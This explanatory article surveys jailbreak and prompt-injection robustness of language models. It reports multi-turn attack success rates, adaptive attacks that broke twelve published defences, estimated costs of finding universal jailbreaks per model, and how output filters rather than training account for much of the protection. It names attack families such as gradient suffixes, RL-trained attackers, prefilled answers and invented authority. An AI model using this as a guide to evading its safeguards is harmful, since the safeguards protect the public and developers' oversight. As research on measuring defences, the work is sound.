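How well a model resists single prompts is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks over a conversation. The networking company Cisco attacked 15 models with single prompts and then over several turns. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time with single prompts and 7.89% to 88.30% of the time in conversations, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 complied over 54 percentage points more often in conversations, while three Amazon models complied less often. These differences are hard to explain if each model has one general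 level of resistance, although a conversation also gives the attacker more attempts.

### Why a fixed set of old attacks overstates robustness

DeepSeek-V4-Pro does well on a standard test. The cloud company Ubicloud gave it 93.5 out of 100 on JailbreakBench's PAIR and GCG attacks. But FAR.AI's three attacks almost always worked against it.

One problem with testing models on old attacks is that developers have had time to train on them, or on very similar prompts. GPT-4o, for example, resisted old suffixes almost completely but still answered most past-tense requests. Another problem is that a real attacker can rewrite a refused prompt and try again, which a test with fixed prompts doesn't measure.

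A fixed test also reports an average, while an attacker needs only one method that works. If pᵢ is the success rate of attack i, then

score on a fixed test = average of the pᵢ in the test

success for a well-informed attacker = largest pᵢ of any attack available

Suppose a patch stops 19 of the 20 attacks in a test, but the last still works 80% of the time. The average success rate across the test is 4%, but an attacker who finds the remaining attack can use it exclusively. The attacker may also have a method that isn't in the test.

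*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) shows the same difference on stronger models. It used four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a majority of three judges had to confirm each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed forms of obfuscation almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that kept adjusting to the model's answers. Both models would have seemed nearly immune if tested only on the obfuscated prompts.

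### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used such attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used gradients, some used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, and others had a language model evolve prompts over many rounds. More than 500 people also took part in a public competition to break some of the defences.

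The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out mistakes by the automated judges. The table shows the results of the automated attacks. Most of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection (hidden instructions) rather than jailbreaks.

| Type of defence | Defence | Attack it should stop | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Circuit breakers | Jailbreak | 100% |
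| | StruQ | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Added instructions | RPO | Jailbreak | 98% |
| | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
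| | MELON | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark where the adaptive attack reached 96%. Fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

People did even better than programs. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competitors as a group succeeded on every task. The group result counts a task if at least one person succeeded, so it doesn't show how well a typical competitor would do.

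Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize. Their evidence supports this for StruQ and MetaSecAlign, but both are defences against prompt injection. The only trained defence against jailbreaks in the study is circuit breakers, which don't teach the model to refuse particular prompts. The study therefore shows that circuit breakers have exploitable gaps, as CodeAttack had already suggested, but it doesn't directly test refusal training on one attack family.

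The study also left out training in which a program updates the attacks as the model learns, as in R2D2. Nasr and colleagues note that in image classification, only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. They did not test consistency training either. That method held up well against the attackers that Han and colleagues trained. But those attackers had only 40 attempts per request and used role-play and similar framings, so a stronger or more varied attacker might have done much better.

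*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes attackers have ample computing power, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of processors isn't truly secure. Some attackers also had information that a real service might hide, such as a filter's confidence score.

A 100% success rate for an attacker with ample resources can hide a real improvement. A patch that made an attack take a hundred times the resources would matter little against a well-funded group, but it could stop many people with less money, time or skill.

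### Measuring the cost of an attack

Suppose it costs an attacker c to try one candidate jailbreak, and each candidate works with probability q, independently of the others. The expected cost of finding one that works is

expected cost = c / q

For example, if each attempt costs $2 and one in 100 works, the expected cost of a jailbreak is $200. A patch that lowers the success rate to one in 10,000 raises the expected cost to $20,000. If all N attempts in a test fail, the success rate q could still be as high as about 3/N (at 95% confidence), so a test that finds no jailbreak sets a minimum for the expected cost but no maximum.

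FAR.AI has estimated such costs for four commercial models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into their basic parts and recombines them. The testers ran several hundred thousand prompts and looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which they define as prompts that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The table shows the estimated cost of finding one in July 2026.

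| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

These results are good evidence that some developers have made their models much harder to jailbreak. The attacks combined familiar techniques in new ways, so the two stronger systems must have resisted many combinations that were not in their training data. FAR.AI cautions that it did not test every attack and deliberately held some back. An expert who learns from each attempt could also find more jailbreaks than the toolkit did, and on some models expertise increased the number found roughly tenfold.

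FAR.AI, which worked with OpenAI on testing GPT-5, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5 had stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse than OpenAI's earlier o3.

In both cases, however, "safeguards" means every defense an attacker must get past to obtain a harmful answer. On the leaderboard, these include refusal training, filters on prompts and answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in these defenses but doesn't measure how much each one contributed.

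### How much the filters contribute

Anthropic's recent releases clearly show the role of filters. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. If training alone had made the model safe enough for general release, Anthropic would have little reason to offer two versions.

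Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. The company found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It attributes Fable's restrictions in these domains to the added safeguards, and admits that its filters still block some harmless requests. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on standard tests of how the model itself handles sensitive requests. These results offer no sign that training had clearly improved the model's own refusals, but the tests also covered subjects such as bias and user wellbeing, so they don't show whether its resistance to jailbreaks changed.

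A test that finds no critical jailbreak may still have found less severe ones. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 in July 2026, it said that its scale for rating jailbreak severity was still an early draft. Soon after the original launch, someone had claimed to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. An attack success rate would be easier for outsiders to check if the judge used to score the attacks were specified.

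Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which blocks the jailbreak behind earlier US export controls in over 99% of cases. Peng and colleagues studied this approach of patching a filter against a known attack in *Rapid Response*. Like their result on known attacks, the 99% figure covers a jailbreak Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show whether the filter would block an unseen family of jailbreaks.

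Filters can also become less strict without any change to the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because too many harmless requests had triggered them. Anthropic kept the restrictions on areas such as virology and toxicology. A test run on Fable 5 in June could therefore give different results in September, even if the model's weights hadn't changed.

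Anthropic could measure the filters' contribution by running the same attacks on Fable 5.2 with its filters on and with all of them off. Comparing Fable with Mythos would give only a partial answer, because Mythos also has some safeguards. To measure training's contribution, Anthropic would need to attack successive models without filters, using the same number of attempts on each and including some attack families that were in none of the models' training data.

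Until a company publishes such a comparison, the best available explanation is that filters account for much of the added effort needed to attack Claude, and that training contributes an unknown amount. The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other well-defended model, doesn't separate the effects of filters and training. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards, and attacking that model still took little effort. Struppek and colleagues estimate that the old public jailbreak took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time, the invented authority 45 minutes and the prefilled answer two and a half hours. DeepSeek and Anthropic also train their models differently, so comparing the two models can't show how well Claude's own refusals would withstand attacks without the filters.
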